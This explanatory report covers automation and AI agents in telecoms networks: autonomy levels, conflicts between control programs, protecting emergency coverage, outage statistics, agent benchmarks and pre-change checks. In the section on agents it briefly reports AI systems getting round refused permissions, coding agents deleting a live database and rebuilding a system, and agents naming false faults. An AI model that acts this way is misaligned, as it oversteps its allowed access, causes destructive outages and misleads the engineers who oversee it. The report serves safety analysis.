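4. Assurance: it keeps comparing the network with the intent. Three months later, another program moves the backup to a cheaper route through a router on the main path. Both paths still carry data, so nobody has lost service, but one router failure would now cut off the control room. The software moves the backup again, or alerts the engineer if no separate route is left.

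Clemm and colleagues call the change in step 4 intent drift. Catching it improves safety because the intent works like a dependency map that the software continuously rechecks. As with any such map, the checks depend on accurate records of where the cables run.

Intent-based control of a network can be divided into two loops. People first set goals for the network, called the intent. In the inner loop, software corrects drift from the intent without a person. In the outer loop, people read the software's reports and change the intent. If the intent is wrong, only the outer loop can fix it, and the inner loop may make things worse in the meantime. For example, an engineer who switches a cell back on by hand could find that the software treats this as drift and switches it off again.

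### From autonomic computing to self-driving networks

In 2001 IBM proposed autonomic computing, named after the part of the nervous system that controls heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), by Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM, describes a design in which a program monitors a system, analyses what it finds, plans a change and carries it out. Today's closed loops have much the same structure. 3GPP brought the idea to mobile networks in 2008, when its first 4G standards included functions that let base stations configure and tune themselves.

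Most of these loops followed rules that people had written, such as "if cell A is above 90%, lower the trigger". In 2017 the computer scientists Nick Feamster and Jennifer Rexford argued in *Why (and How) Networks Should Run Themselves* that networks should use their own measurements to work out how to meet high-level goals. By then, engineers had started to talk about "self-driving networks".

A driverless car that can't handle a situation can usually reach a minimal risk condition by stopping, but stopping a network cuts off the people who depend on it. The closest equivalent for a network controller is to leave the last working settings in place, which is safe only while they still suit the network.

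### Who decides and who acts at each level

TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) divides the work between people and software like this:

| Level | Who sets the goal | Who watches and analyses | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People | People | People | People |
| 1, assisted | People | People, with some help in watching | People | People and software |
| 2, partial | People | People and software | People | Software |
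| 3, conditional | People | Software watches, and both analyse | People and software | Software |
| 4, high | People and software | Software | Software | Software |
| 5, full | Software | Software | Software | Software |

3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* divides the tasks in the same way. It adds that, at every level, a decision reviewed by a person overrides a conflicting decision by the software.

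In the earlier example of a crowded cell next to a concert, Level 2 software might report the crowding, and an engineer would choose a new handover trigger for the software to install. At Level 3, the software would choose the trigger itself in cases that the engineer's rules cover. At Level 4, the engineer would ask for good call quality around the venue, and the software would work out the rules as well. The move to Level 4 matters most for safety, because the written limits from Level 3 can disappear unless the operator keeps them separately.

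The levels do not measure danger. At Level 2 a person makes every decision, but software carries it out, so one bad instruction could reach every router in seconds. A level also applies to one kind of work in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio access network. Below Level 5, it does not show how the operator runs everything else.

### An energy target with no condition on emergency calls

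Suppose an engineer gives a Level 4 controller the intent "cut radio energy use by 20%". The region has 1,000 cells that use equal amounts of power, so the controller can meet the target by keeping 200 of them off. It picks the 200 with the least traffic, because this affects the fewest customers.

Of these 200 cells, 180 overlap with other cells that can serve their phones. The other 20 provide the only signal from any operator in a remote valley or on a stretch of road. The controller switches off all 200, and energy use falls by exactly 20%.

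The usual measurements may improve, because calls attempted from phones without a signal aren't counted as failed. But if each of the 20 cells normally carried one emergency call a month, 240 calls a year now have no network. At roughly one death per 575 failed calls, the rate in recent outages, that would mean about 0.4 deaths a year.

The cells with the least traffic are often in remote places with no alternative, so a controller designed to affect as few customers as possible will tend to choose cells that people can't do without in an emergency.

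Leaving out a condition can change the result considerably. *Quantifying the Energy-Saving and QoS Trade-Off in Traffic Offloading* (2026) used a commercial operator's records to calculate how long 5G cells could stay off while 4G cells took over their traffic. With no condition on service, they could stay off for up to 79% of the week. Requiring a speed of 15 megabits a second reduced this to 46%, and requiring 20 megabits a second reduced it to 30%. These are best cases, because the calculation assumed ideal switching decisions. The figures concern speed rather than loss of service, since callers would still have had a 4G signal.

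A safer version of the intent might read:

"Cut radio energy use by 20% from the same month last year, on these conditions:

- Wherever our cells let a phone make an emergency call today, at least one of our cells stays on and can carry the call.
- Where a second cell also covers the place, it stays on or can wake within 30 seconds if the first one fails.
- A sleeping cell wakes by itself if it loses contact with the controller.
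- If the target and these conditions conflict, miss the target and tell the duty engineer."

The first condition is limited to "our cells" because two operators with similar software could each switch off a cell while relying on the other's for coverage. The operator would have to check coverage with test phones or signal surveys, not traffic records.

The condition should also be strict. Let x be 1 for a cell that is on and 0 for one that is asleep. A strict condition requires that for every place covered today,

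sum of x over the cells that cover it ≥ 1.

Engineers sometimes use a penalty instead and tell the software to minimise

energy used + w × number of places without coverage.

This makes the software switch off a cell whenever doing so saves more than w for each place that loses its signal. In the example, the strict condition keeps the 20 valley cells on, so the controller has to find 20 busier cells with overlapping coverage to switch off instead, or accept a saving of 18%.

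Conditions can also fail to serve their purpose. An example in RFC 9315 instructs a network to maximise utilisation unless service levels fall 20% or more below their historical mean. Losing the 20 valley cells would barely change a regional mean, so it probably wouldn't trigger such a condition.

It would be unwise to rely on every engineer who sets an energy target to remember emergency calls. Clemm and colleagues suggest putting security requirements in a "deeper" level of intent that overrides the others and that staff can't change through regular operations. An operator could put its condition on emergency coverage there too.

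### Two programs on one open radio network

In an open radio access network, equipment and software from different suppliers connect through shared standards. A central controller runs small programs called xApps, which may come from different companies. *QACM* (2024) notes that these programs typically don't share information with one another.

The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the specifications, distinguishes three kinds of conflict, as *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (2023) explains:

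- Direct: two programs change the same setting, for example when one raises a cell's power and the other lowers it.
- Indirect: they change different settings that affect the same thing. Antenna angle and the handover trigger both move the boundary between two cells.
- Implicit: each program pursues its own goal, and together they harm the network in a way that isn't obvious.

Suppose it is night in a village that only two cells, C and D, can reach. An energy-saving program puts a cell to sleep when its load falls below 20% and wakes it when its neighbours' average load exceeds 70%. *Large-scale wireless network management via Open-RAN Tandem Apps* (2026) describes similar rules, though the numbers here are invented. A load-balancing program spreads phones evenly between the two cells.

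| Programs running | Cell C | Cell D |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 5% |
| Energy saving only | 30% | Asleep |
| Load balancing only | 15% | 15% |
| Both | Asleep | Asleep |

Each program is harmless by itself, but together they first even out the load, bringing both cells below 20%, and then put both to sleep in the same cycle. The village has no signal, and the cells may not wake until morning, because a sleeping neighbour carries no load.

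The design in the Tandem Apps paper has a partial safeguard, since a third program has to move phones in use out of a cell before the cell sleeps. If both cells were closing, those phones would have nowhere to go. But a phone that is switched on and not in use doesn't need moving, so both cells could still close if nobody was using a phone.

The same rules can make a cell sleep and wake repeatedly, which engineers call ping-pong. When this happens and too many users lose service, the Tandem Apps design lowers the threshold for sleeping. With a threshold of 10%, both village cells would stay on.

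Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent or resolve such conflicts:

- Hierarchy: in *Towards Energy- and QoS-aware Load Balancing for 5G Advanced* (2025), a slow program decides which cells are on, about once every nine minutes, and a fast one only moves phones among those cells. They can't contradict each other. But if a cell failed, its sleeping neighbour might take nine minutes to wake, unless something else woke it.
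- Priority: the operator ranks the programs, and the higher one gets its way. This is simple and predictable, but it can sacrifice the other program's goal entirely.
- Cancelling or dampening: the controller blocks a change or makes it smaller. Dampening suits power levels better than sleep, since a cell can't be half asleep.
- Bargaining: the controller looks for a compromise. One method maximises the product of the programs' scores, so a setting that is terrible for one of them scores badly overall. The method in QACM tries to keep each program's service above a minimum.

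The controller also has to detect the conflict. *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2024) proposes waiting until a measurement falls below its limit, then checking which program last changed a relevant setting. In simulation, the method took about half a millisecond and classified every conflict correctly. It would not have helped the village unless the operator measured coverage there.

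Two years later, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, asked when a conflict is worth resolving. They simulated four programs, nine radio units and 100 users, which produced about 118 conflicts per run. Their controller resolved 20% of them, ignored 13% and kept watching the rest. Its net benefit per intervention was 3.9 times that of resolving everything, but this makes the controller look better than it was. Averaged over all conflicts, resolving everything gave a slightly higher net benefit (0.034 against 0.027), and intervening whenever the expected benefit exceeded the cost did best (0.047).

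Load balancing and energy saving had the mildest conflict of the six pairs in that simulation, so the village example probably describes a rare event. Most of the evidence also comes from simulations, although *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025) used a physical testbed.

All these methods balance the programs' goals against one another. If neither program has emergency coverage as a goal, even a perfect compromise can remove that coverage. The controller above the programs should therefore enforce the strict coverage condition by rejecting any change that would violate it.

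### Where operators stand

In August 2026, NGMN put most operators at Level 2 or 3 of network autonomy. TM Forum, which checks and certifies operators' levels, reported 40 validations for 17 operators in June, according to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026). TM Forum awarded more than 35 validations at an event in November (TeleSemana, *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas*, 2026).

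Each validation covers a narrow task. The Australian broadband company NBN Co earned one for managing a weather condition that bends radio signals and disrupts its fixed wireless service. Its system predicts the disruption, finds the cause, applies a fix and can roll it back, with no person involved "in the standard operational flow". TeleSemana's *DNB y Ericsson obtienen de TM Forum una validación de nivel 4* (2026) reports that Malaysia's DNB and its supplier Ericsson received a Level 4 validation that month for handling faults in the radio network.

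Forty validations among 17 operators is an average of between two and three each. TM Forum lists 11 kinds of operation and about six parts of a network, or about 66 combinations, though not all exist in practice. An operator with two or three validations may therefore run almost everything else at a lower level. A validated score can also be below 4. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* reports that the Thai operator AIS raised its score for radio fault management from 3.2 to 3.8 in about a year.

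Surveys of whole companies give different results. In a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% said their company was at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. With so few respondents, that rise could easily be chance. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* contrasts this with an Accenture study that put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. Accenture's figure is hard to reconcile with NGMN's estimate. The differences may be partly due to how the levels were measured, since TM Forum found its own questionnaire too subjective.

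Some executives say operators overstate how automated their networks are. Kailem Anderson of Blue Planet, which sells network automation software, said in Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026) that one very large North American carrier privately admits to being between Levels 1 and 2. His colleague Gabriele Di Piazza argued that automating a single function isn't Level 4. TM Forum's definition does allow Level 4 in "select scenarios", so Di Piazza is objecting to the definition. Both men also have a product to sell to operators that are behind. Still, an assessor should give little weight to a company-wide level and ask which tasks the software controls, in which part of the network, and what happens outside the standard flow.

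### What AI agents add, and why operators restrict them

Rule-based software can't resolve a fault that doesn't match its rules, so staff from several teams have to investigate. AI agents could take over some of this work. In an example from NGMN, a customer reports a fault, and a supervising agent assigns a radio agent to investigate. The radio agent identifies a possible cause, but with low confidence. A core network agent may identify a different one, so the supervising agent compares the two and chooses a repair. NGMN expects agents to use existing controllers as tools, not replace them. Conventional software would still run the fastest control loops, because agents can be too slow for decisions that take milliseconds.

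In *Networks that reason and act*, the supplier Ericsson estimates that agents could automatically resolve up to 70% of routine incidents. It also warns that generative AI can invent facts and answer the same question differently each time, and that an agent that lacks permission for something may rephrase its request and find another way in. The journalist James Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, mentions an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after being refused.

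Operators therefore limit what agents may do. According to Pearce, agents currently analyse data, find faults and recommend actions, and acting without human involvement is a longer-term aim. Daws (2026) reports in *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* that TM Forum urged operators in September 2026 to limit agents' authority and verify their actions. NGMN wants each agent to have a narrow role, access that expires when the job is done, and human approval for high-risk steps. It also notes that an agent that keeps learning might later fail a test it once passed.

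NGMN proposes giving agents more freedom as they prove reliable. This is sensible for routine work but weak protection against rare disasters. An agent that has made 1,000 changes without harm could still cause harm in up to 0.3% of changes, at the 95% confidence level. At 10,000 changes a year, that would be up to 30 harmful ones. The agent's record may also come from easy tasks, and so be a poor guide to how it would perform on difficult ones.

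Human approval has limits too. If an agent proposes 200 changes in an eight-hour shift, the reviewer has less than two and a half minutes for each. Approval works better when the agent asks rarely and shows the reviewer what could go wrong.

### Choosing a level for each task

An operator can choose a level by asking four questions about each task:

1. Reversibility: can someone undo a wrong change before it harms anyone, and does undoing it restore service? AT&T removed its error in 2024 within about two hours, but the outage lasted at least twelve.
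2. Reach: how much could a wrong decision affect before something stops it? Software that controls one cell at a time may still put 5,000 cells to sleep in the same minute.
3. Speed: how long can the task wait for a person before the wait does harm?
4. Safety services: which rows of the dependency map use this part of the network, and do their backups use it too?

The third question can conflict with the others. Asking a person to approve each decision is worthwhile if

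p × r × H > D,

where p is the chance that the software is wrong, r is the share of its errors that the person catches, H is the harm from an error, and D is the harm from waiting. H and D need the same unit, such as minutes without emergency coverage.

Suppose a mast fails and software can cover the gap from neighbouring masts. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 times, each error loses 60 minutes of coverage, and a human reviewer catches half the errors, then requiring approval saves an average of 0.03 minutes of coverage per decision. If approval takes ten minutes, the delay loses over 300 times as much coverage as the review saves, so the software should act alone. Planned work on an emergency call gateway can wait, so delaying it does almost no harm, and even a reviewer who catches few errors is worth having.

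Applied to tasks from earlier examples, the questions might give these levels:

| Task | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Speed needed | Effect on safety services | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move phones between overlapping cells | Yes, in seconds | A few cells | Seconds | Small, if emergency calls keep a signal | 4 |
| Wake a sleeping cell | Yes | One cell | Seconds | Usually helpful | 4 |
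| Put a cell to sleep | Yes, if it can wake by itself | One cell, or thousands at once | Hours | Could remove the only signal | 3, from a list that a person has approved |
| Reroute traffic around a cut cable | Usually | A region | Seconds | Could put a service and its backup on one path | 3, within fixed limits |
| Shut down masts when the core fails | Slowly, since phones must reconnect | Whole network | Minutes | Helpful if the core has failed, harmful if not | 3, after two independent signs of failure |
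| Lock an emergency call gateway | Yes, but failed calls can't be recovered | Several states | Can wait | Direct | 2 |
| Change core routing filters or the time source | Perhaps not for hours | Whole network | Can usually wait | Affects almost every service | 2 |

These levels are judgements, and an operator with better safeguards could justify higher ones. When a task is both urgent and dangerous, people can decide beforehand what the software may do and leave only the timing to it. Opposite actions, such as waking a cell and putting one to sleep, can have different levels.

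The software's level of control should drop automatically when the reasons for it no longer hold, for example if a controller's measurements stop arriving or two programs keep reversing each other's changes. Someone on shift then has to take over the task, so the operator should not give software more control than its staff could take over by hand. The operator should also assess programs together if they can change the same cells. In the village example, an assessor who looked at load balancing and energy saving separately would have found no problem with either.

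## Judging whether automation makes outages rarer or worse

Supporters of automation argue that it removes the human errors that cause many outages. Critics argue that it makes failures fewer but larger, and leaves staff less able to step in. Both could be right, since a network can fail less often but do more harm each time.

### The case on each side

AT&T's 2024 outage began when an employee added equipment with the wrong settings, and Rogers' 2022 outage began when staff deleted a filter. Software that always applied tested settings and could not skip a check might have prevented both.

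In a project description published by TM Forum, the Indonesian operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison says that using AI agents to handle faults led to 19% fewer incidents and 56% fewer "loss hours". If those are hours of lost service, the average incident also became about 46% smaller, the opposite of what critics predict. But the description includes no comparison with similar networks without agents. Indosat also credits the project with 29% more traffic and about 10% more revenue per user, so other things were probably changing at the same time.

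The position paper *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) goes further and proposes that an agent with a view of the whole network should diagnose faults, write repairs and reroute traffic by itself.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case for the other side in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Her argument has several parts:

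- Designers automate the tasks they understand, so people are left with the ones nobody could work out how to automate.
- People lose skills they don't use, but they have to take over when something unusual has happened and they need those skills most.
- People are bad at watching a system that hardly ever fails.
- Automation can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

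Lisanne Bainbridge concluded in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. An engineer who used to repair 50 faults a year might see only two or three once software handles 95% of them, and those would be the ones the software could not fix. Practice in restoring a network by hand therefore becomes more important as automation improves.

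Bainbridge explains how automation could make failures worse, but she had no outage counts to show how often it does. In telecoms and cloud outages, automation has both done harm and helped. In 2025, AWS's engineers had to stop an automatic health checker that was removing working equipment, while Bell's software rerouted many 911 calls in 2026 faster than anyone could have by hand.

### What the outage statistics can show

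The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, collects reports of major telecoms incidents from national authorities. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025), which appears to be its latest annual report, counts 188 incidents, the most since the series began in 2012. It measures the size of an incident in user-hours, the number of users affected multiplied by the hours it lasted.

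| Cause | Incidents | Share of incidents | User-hours lost | User-hours per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 | 60% | 548 million | 4.8 million |
| Human errors | 35 | 19% | 402 million | 11.5 million |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 605 million | 24.2 million |
| Malicious actions | 15 | 8% | 184 million | 12.3 million |

The top two rows both include faulty software changes and updates. Authorities classified 13 of these incidents as human errors and, it seems, the other 16 as system failures. Together the 29 incidents caused the loss of 524 million user-hours (515 million in the report's summary), about 30% of the total and more than any other technical cause.

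Even if automating network changes prevented every faulty change, 85% of the incidents would remain, including 41 that involved cut cables. Automation could shorten some of those by rerouting traffic.

In Naydenov and colleagues' figures, total losses fell from 3,906 million user-hours in 2023 to 1,743 million in 2024, although the number of incidents rose from 156 to 188. Losses from faulty software changes fell by 2,207 million user-hours, slightly more than the whole decline, so losses from other causes barely changed. (This is approximate, because one incident can have several causes.) The number of faulty changes rose from about 23 to 29. A few enormous failures in 2023 probably explain the drop in losses. Naydenov and colleagues suggest that networks may be getting more resilient, but losses would also fall in a year without such failures even if the networks had not improved.

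ENISA's statistics cannot show whether automation makes outages rarer or worse, because the categories don't distinguish changes made by people from changes made by software. If an engineer's mistake in a script misconfigured 1,000 routers, an authority could reasonably classify the incident as either human error or system failure.

The number of changes is also missing. Suppose software made the change in 20 of the 29 incidents and people made it in the other nine. Software would be over eight times safer per change than people if it made 95% of all changes, but more than twice as dangerous if it made half of them.

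No regulator appears to publish how many changes operators attempt and what share of them fail, so national figures don't show whether automation makes outages rarer or worse. Portugal's regulator, Anacom, recorded 6% more incidents in 2025, and lisboeta.news' *Anacom says security incidents increased by 6% in 2025* (2026) lists failures by outside suppliers and accidents or natural phenomena as the main causes.

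### How well AI agents find faults

Tests of AI agents are more direct evidence, although none of them used a live network. Early ones were quite limited: NetConfEval mostly asked models to write configurations without a running network, and NetArena, first released as NetPress, used a single router. Five newer tests are more realistic:

- Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting*, put faults into emulated networks, which are working software copies, and asked agents to detect, locate and explain them.
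- Yan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CTBench*, based 126 fault-finding tasks on real maintenance cases and replayed output recorded from several manufacturers' equipment.
- Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026), in *FaulT-Bench*, wrote fault reports, or tickets, for 200 cases. In 72 of them the network was healthy and the ticket was wrong.
- Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, asked nine models to repair 231 faulty network configurations, without a chance to try out the repair first.
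- Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *NetConfArena*, set agents 480 configuration tasks on emulated networks and let them check and correct their work.

| Test | Job | Best model or models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Find a fault | GPT-5 | Detected 89%, located 69%, explained 55% |
| Yan and colleagues | Find a fault | GPT-5.5 | 48% exactly right, against 81% for human experts |
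| Tseng and colleagues | Find a fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 | Average score of 0.93 out of 1 when the ticket was accurate |
| Protogeros and colleagues | Repair a fault | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% fully repaired with nothing else broken |
| Liu and colleagues | Configure a network | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85% passed |

By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had replaced all their models in this table with stronger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now. They are more useful for showing which parts of the job are harder.

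Test conditions matter as much as the model. In tests by Tseng and colleagues, agents did well on networks of 4 to 32 devices with accurate tickets. Yan and colleagues tested agents on networks that mixed equipment from different manufacturers, and sometimes blocked the command that would have exposed the fault directly. GPT-5.5 got 67% of the tasks right when few manufacturers or device types were involved, but 39% when there were many.

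Yan and colleagues, most of whom work for the equipment maker Huawei, also found that in 47 of its 60 correct diagnoses, GPT-5.5 had not collected all the evidence that experts considered necessary. The count may be too high, because the test gave credit for only one set of commands and an agent could have proved the fault another way. Still, an engineer who has to approve a repair needs to see why the agent chose it.

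Agents are fast. GPT-5 took about six minutes per fault in Wang and colleagues' test, while the experts in Yan and colleagues' study needed 40 to 60 minutes per task, though their tasks were probably harder. An agent that suggests a likely cause within minutes could shorten an outage even if it is wrong half the time, as long as someone checks the suggestion before acting on it.

Large internet companies already use AI this way. Wang and colleagues report that Alibaba's BiAn system, which assists its engineers, located the faulty device in 95.5% of 357 incidents. Meta uses Confucius, a system of several agents, to help manage its networks. Neither company has released the data behind its tests, so outsiders can't tell how hard the incidents were or whether the systems would work as well on a phone network.

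### Why a safe repair is harder

In Protogeros and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 scored about 77% both for locating faults and for diagnosing them, three times its rate of full repairs. A full repair had to correct every fault, up to eight in total, without breaking anything that had worked before. The researchers checked this by simulating where traffic would go and comparing the result with a list of requirements, such as "router A can reach network B".

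They also gave credit for partial repairs. If F is the number of broken requirements that the model fixed, U the number it left broken and R the number of working ones that it broke, then

fix score = F ÷ (F + U + R)

regression rate = R ÷ (F + U + R).

GPT-5.2 had a higher fix score than the older GPT-5.1 (58% against 45%), but also a higher regression rate (8.6% against 5.3%). Claude 4.5 Opus fully repaired almost as many cases as GPT-5.2, with a regression rate of 3.5%. An operator choosing between these two by repairs alone would have picked GPT-5.2, which did more than twice as much new damage as Claude 4.5 Opus.

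Better tools reduce the damage. In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, on the same 231 cases in three ways. The last column shows what each regression rate would mean for a fault that broke 1,000 requirements.

| How GPT-5 mini worked | Fix score | Regression rate | Working requirements broken |
|---|---|---|---|
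| One attempt | 33.9% | 13.3% | 153 |
| Several steps, with tools for reading and editing settings | 45.2% | 4.4% | 46 |
| The same, with a program that checks each repair | 40.8% | 1.3% | 13 |

The checking program made the model more cautious, so it fixed less but broke much less. This is usually worthwhile for a network that carries emergency calls, because an engineer can finish an incomplete repair. But the checker used the same list of requirements as the final scoring. Nobody has a complete list for a real network, so the checker would miss damage to anything left off it.

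Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own test. It checks only for unwanted effects that the instructions explicitly forbid, so an agent could pass while cutting off a part of the network not mentioned in the task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 85% is therefore an upper limit on how often it configured the network safely.

Sometimes the safest response to a fault report is to change nothing. When Tseng and colleagues gave agents a false report about a healthy network, the agents that answered named a fault 17% of the time. In most of these cases, the agent disproved the reported problem but kept looking until it found something harmless to blame. SADE, an agent with extra diagnostic instructions, named a fault more often (24%) than a plain agent using the same model (11%).

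The false alarm rate rose to 47% when tickets named no device or address. If 200 of an operator's 1,000 tickets concerned healthy equipment, its agents would propose between 34 and 94 unnecessary repairs. Asking callers and help desk staff for specific details would reduce this number, because agents can check a specific claim and reject it if it is wrong.

None of these tests is designed to measure whether emergency calls still work, so an agent could get full marks on all of them without anyone knowing whether it would lock an emergency call gateway. They mostly cover routers, switches and servers, and leave out much of the radio access network and the mobile core. The survey *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026) likewise concludes that existing tests don't capture the complexity of telecoms networks.

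### Outages in which an AI agent made the change

The best-known cases come from computing. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at AWS had let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, make a change the previous December. The tool deleted and rebuilt the system it was working on, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, because an engineer had wider access than intended, and that a person or any other tool could have done the same. It said the outage had affected only a cost-tracking tool in one region. An employee quoted by the newspaper called such outages small but entirely foreseeable.

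The two accounts are compatible. Somebody gave the agent too much access, and the agent then made a destructive choice. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented the outage, but this doesn't show that an agent with wide access is as safe as an engineer with the same access, and one incident isn't enough evidence to settle that question.

An earlier case caused less disagreement. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin said Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive called this unacceptable, and the company began separating test databases from live ones.

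Neither case involved a telecoms network or injured anyone. Investigators have not traced the major outages at Optus, Telstra, Bell, AT&T or Rogers to an AI agent, and no telecoms outage with injuries appears to have been publicly traced to one. This is only weak evidence that agents are safe, because operators still rarely let them act alone and outage reports often leave out who or what made a change.

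### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft, the FAA, Apple and other organisations had major failures within days of each other in November 2026. In *Eight outages in six days*, Nandlall (2026) asks whether the cause was a coordinated attack, faster software changes or something people had overlooked for years.

The timing alone can't answer this. If major outages happen independently, the chance of seeing eight within some six-day period during a year depends heavily on how common they are:

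| Major outages in a normal year | Chance of eight within six days |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 150 | About 60% |

Whether the cluster is unusual therefore depends on what counts as a major outage, and people tend to decide that after noticing the cluster. The failures could also have shared a supplier or some other cause unrelated to AI. The FAA's ground stop, at least, began when a technician installed a device by hand. To test whether faster software changes caused the outages, an investigator would need to know the cause of each one and how many changes each organisation made before and during that week.

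### Why a short trial can't settle it

An operator could try to answer the question with its own trial. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of making n changes in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance drops to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so 1,000 harmless changes give the earlier limit of 0.3%, or about 1 in 333.

Ruling out rarer failures at the same 95% confidence level takes far longer:

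| Failure rate to rule out | Changes needed without a failure | Time at 10,000 changes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About four months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 years |

Showing that software is safer than people is harder still. If people cause an outage in one of every 1,000 changes and software in one of every 2,000, a trial needs about 47,000 changes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If outages are a hundred times rarer in both groups, it needs 4.7 million from each.

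The calculation also assumes that the changes are independent and that the software stays the same. If the supplier replaces the AI model halfway through, the earlier results may no longer apply.

A trial can even suggest that automation reduces losses when it increases them. For example, an operator's staff might cause 20 small outages a year, each losing 10,000 user-hours of service. If automation cuts these to five a year but also causes an outage that loses 20 million user-hours once every 20 years, average losses rise from 200,000 user-hours a year to 1.05 million. A one-year trial would have a 95% chance of missing the large outage and showing a 75% reduction in losses. A five-year trial would still miss it 78% of the time.

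An operator has more events to study if it counts near misses as well as outages. If one wrong change in 100 leads to an outage, recording every wrong change, including those that a check blocked or staff quickly reversed, yields 100 times as many events. But the operator can't assume that software and people have the same ratio of near misses to outages, because an engineer may notice a mistake on one router before repeating it on the next.

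## Checking each automated change and limiting its reach

No trial of practical length can rule out rare, serious mistakes, so an operator has to assume that some automated changes will be wrong. The operator can catch many of these before applying them, and can limit how many callers the rest affect and for how long. The table lists the checks in the order an operator would apply them.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
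|---|---|---|
| Before: compare input data with independent measurements | Wrong data about traffic or working links | Small errors, and faults that corrupt both measurements |
| Before: prove properties of the new settings | Missing routes and filters that block calls | Software faults, overload, and anything the property leaves out |
| Before: rehearse on a simulated copy | Bad interactions between devices | Anything that differs between the copy and the network |
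| During: staged rollout and limits on change | Faults that show up in an early stage | Faults peculiar to a late stage |
| During: rollback unless confirmed | Changes that do damage quickly or lock engineers out | Faults that appear after confirmation |
| After: emergency test calls in every area | Failed emergency calls that normal traffic hides | Phones and places outside the test |

### Comparing input data with independent measurements

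*CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed five years of major outages on a large cloud company's long-distance network. More than a third began with wrong input to the central controller, which uses data on how much traffic each location sends to every other and which links are working. In one case, a faulty update made regional programs report before all their routers had answered, so the combined map lacked about a third of the real capacity. The controller calculated the best routes for that map, and the network became congested.

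The controller did check its input, but only for an empty map or an empty region. Such fixed checks catch impossible values, such as Telstra's date in 2006, but let plausible errors through. CrossCheck, a program by researchers at Google and two universities, instead compares the input with what the routers are measuring at that moment:

1. It collects traffic counts, link status and forwarding tables directly from the routers.
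2. It corrects faulty counts. What leaves one end of a link should arrive at the other, and what enters a router should leave it, so each link's load has several estimates. The program takes the value that most of them support.
3. It calculates how much traffic each link should carry if the controller's input is right.
4. It raises an alarm if too many links disagree. A broken counter causes mismatches around one router, while wrong input causes them along whole routes. On the network in the study, the alarm went off unless more than 71.4% of links matched to within about 5.6%.

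The program ran for four weeks on live data but could not block anything. It raised no false alarms and caught the one known fault, a database that had counted all traffic twice. Staff took most of three days to notice that fault by other means. In simulations, the program caught every error that changed total traffic by at least 5%, and 74% of those that changed it by 2% to 3%.

A single real fault is weak evidence that the program works, though the simulations also support it. Emergency calls make up far less than 2% of traffic, so the program would not detect that they were missing from its input. It also takes up to ten seconds, which is too slow for the fastest radio control loops.

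A mobile operator could apply the same idea by comparing a cell's load counter with the traffic on its backhaul. This would reveal a counter stuck at 40% in a full cell. The two figures should come from different equipment, because if the base station reported both, a single fault there could corrupt both.

### Proving where packets can go

Correct input can still lead to bad settings. Batfish, an open-source tool, works out what a set of router configurations would do before anyone installs them. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, describe how it works:

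1. It translates each router's configuration from the manufacturer's language into a common form.
2. It simulates the routers exchanging routes until nothing changes. This produces each router's forwarding table, which lists the link to use for each range of addresses.
3. It combines the tables and filters into a map, and labels every link with the packets that may use it.
4. It starts with a set of packets at one point and passes them along every link, keeping only those that the label allows. It repeats this until no new packets arrive anywhere. The packets that have reached the destination are the answer.

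Suppose router R1 splits emergency calls evenly between R2 and R3, and a new filter on the link to R3 lets through only engineers' remote logins. Batfish would check all the call packets at R1 and find that those sent through R2 arrive but those sent through R3 are blocked. A single test call would have an even chance of going through R2 and missing the fault. Batfish describes sets of packets with logical formulas, so it can cover every possible address without trying each one. The analysis takes minutes, even for networks with thousands of devices.

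*Network Analysis with Parametric NetKAT* (2026) describes a Batfish query that compares two versions of a network and finds differences in where packets can go. This helps catch side effects in parts of the network that a change was not supposed to touch.

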